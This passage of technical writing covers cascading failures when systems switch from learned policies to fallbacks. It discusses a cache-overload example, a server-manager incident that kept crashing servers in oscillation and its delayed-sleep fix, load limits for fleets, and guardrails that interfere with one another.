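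Huang and colleagues give a similar example without a learned policy. A database can handle 300 requests a second, and a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the operator serve 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Engineering errors and surges in load triggered most of the incidents they describe, rather than a switch from a learned policy to a fallback, so the evidence for this danger is indirect. Waymo's confirmation backlog is perhaps the closest real case, since many cars requested confirmation from the same remote staff at once.

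An automatic repair can also keep a failure going, as Farahbakhsh and colleagues found when they analysed an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A hand-designed manager monitored regular signals from the platform's servers. If a server stopped sending them, the manager put it to sleep and woke a replacement. After several servers crashed, the others became so busy that they missed their signals, and the manager put them to sleep too. This took effect at once, but the replacements took longer to wake, so the servers still running had even more work and missed their signals in turn. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed ones had recovered.

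They redesigned the manager to wake the replacement first and put the old server to sleep only after a delay. The delay must be longer than the time the replacement takes to wake plus the time the manager waits for a signal. If waking takes 60 seconds and the manager waits 10 for a signal, the delay must exceed 70. They proved that this version recovers from any temporary set of crashes, assuming that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. The proof doesn't require the manager to identify why the servers stopped signalling.

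The equivalent for learned policies would be to start the fallback before stopping the policy, and to switch them over in groups small enough for the rest of the system to absorb. In the example with 20 servers, that means no more than 13 on the fallback at a time. But switching in groups leaves suspect policies running for longer, which may be unacceptable if they are causing harm. The other option is to apply the Boeing 777's rule to the whole fleet and never take on more load than the fallbacks could handle together. That limits the 20 servers to 1,400 requests a second and gives up the 600 that the learned policies added.

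Guardrails can also interfere with one another. Saxena and colleagues warn that correcting one violation may cause another, so that the system swings between the two. For example, if one guardrail turns a policy off because it is unfair and another turns it back on because the fallback is slow, the system never settles, even though both guardrails work as intended.
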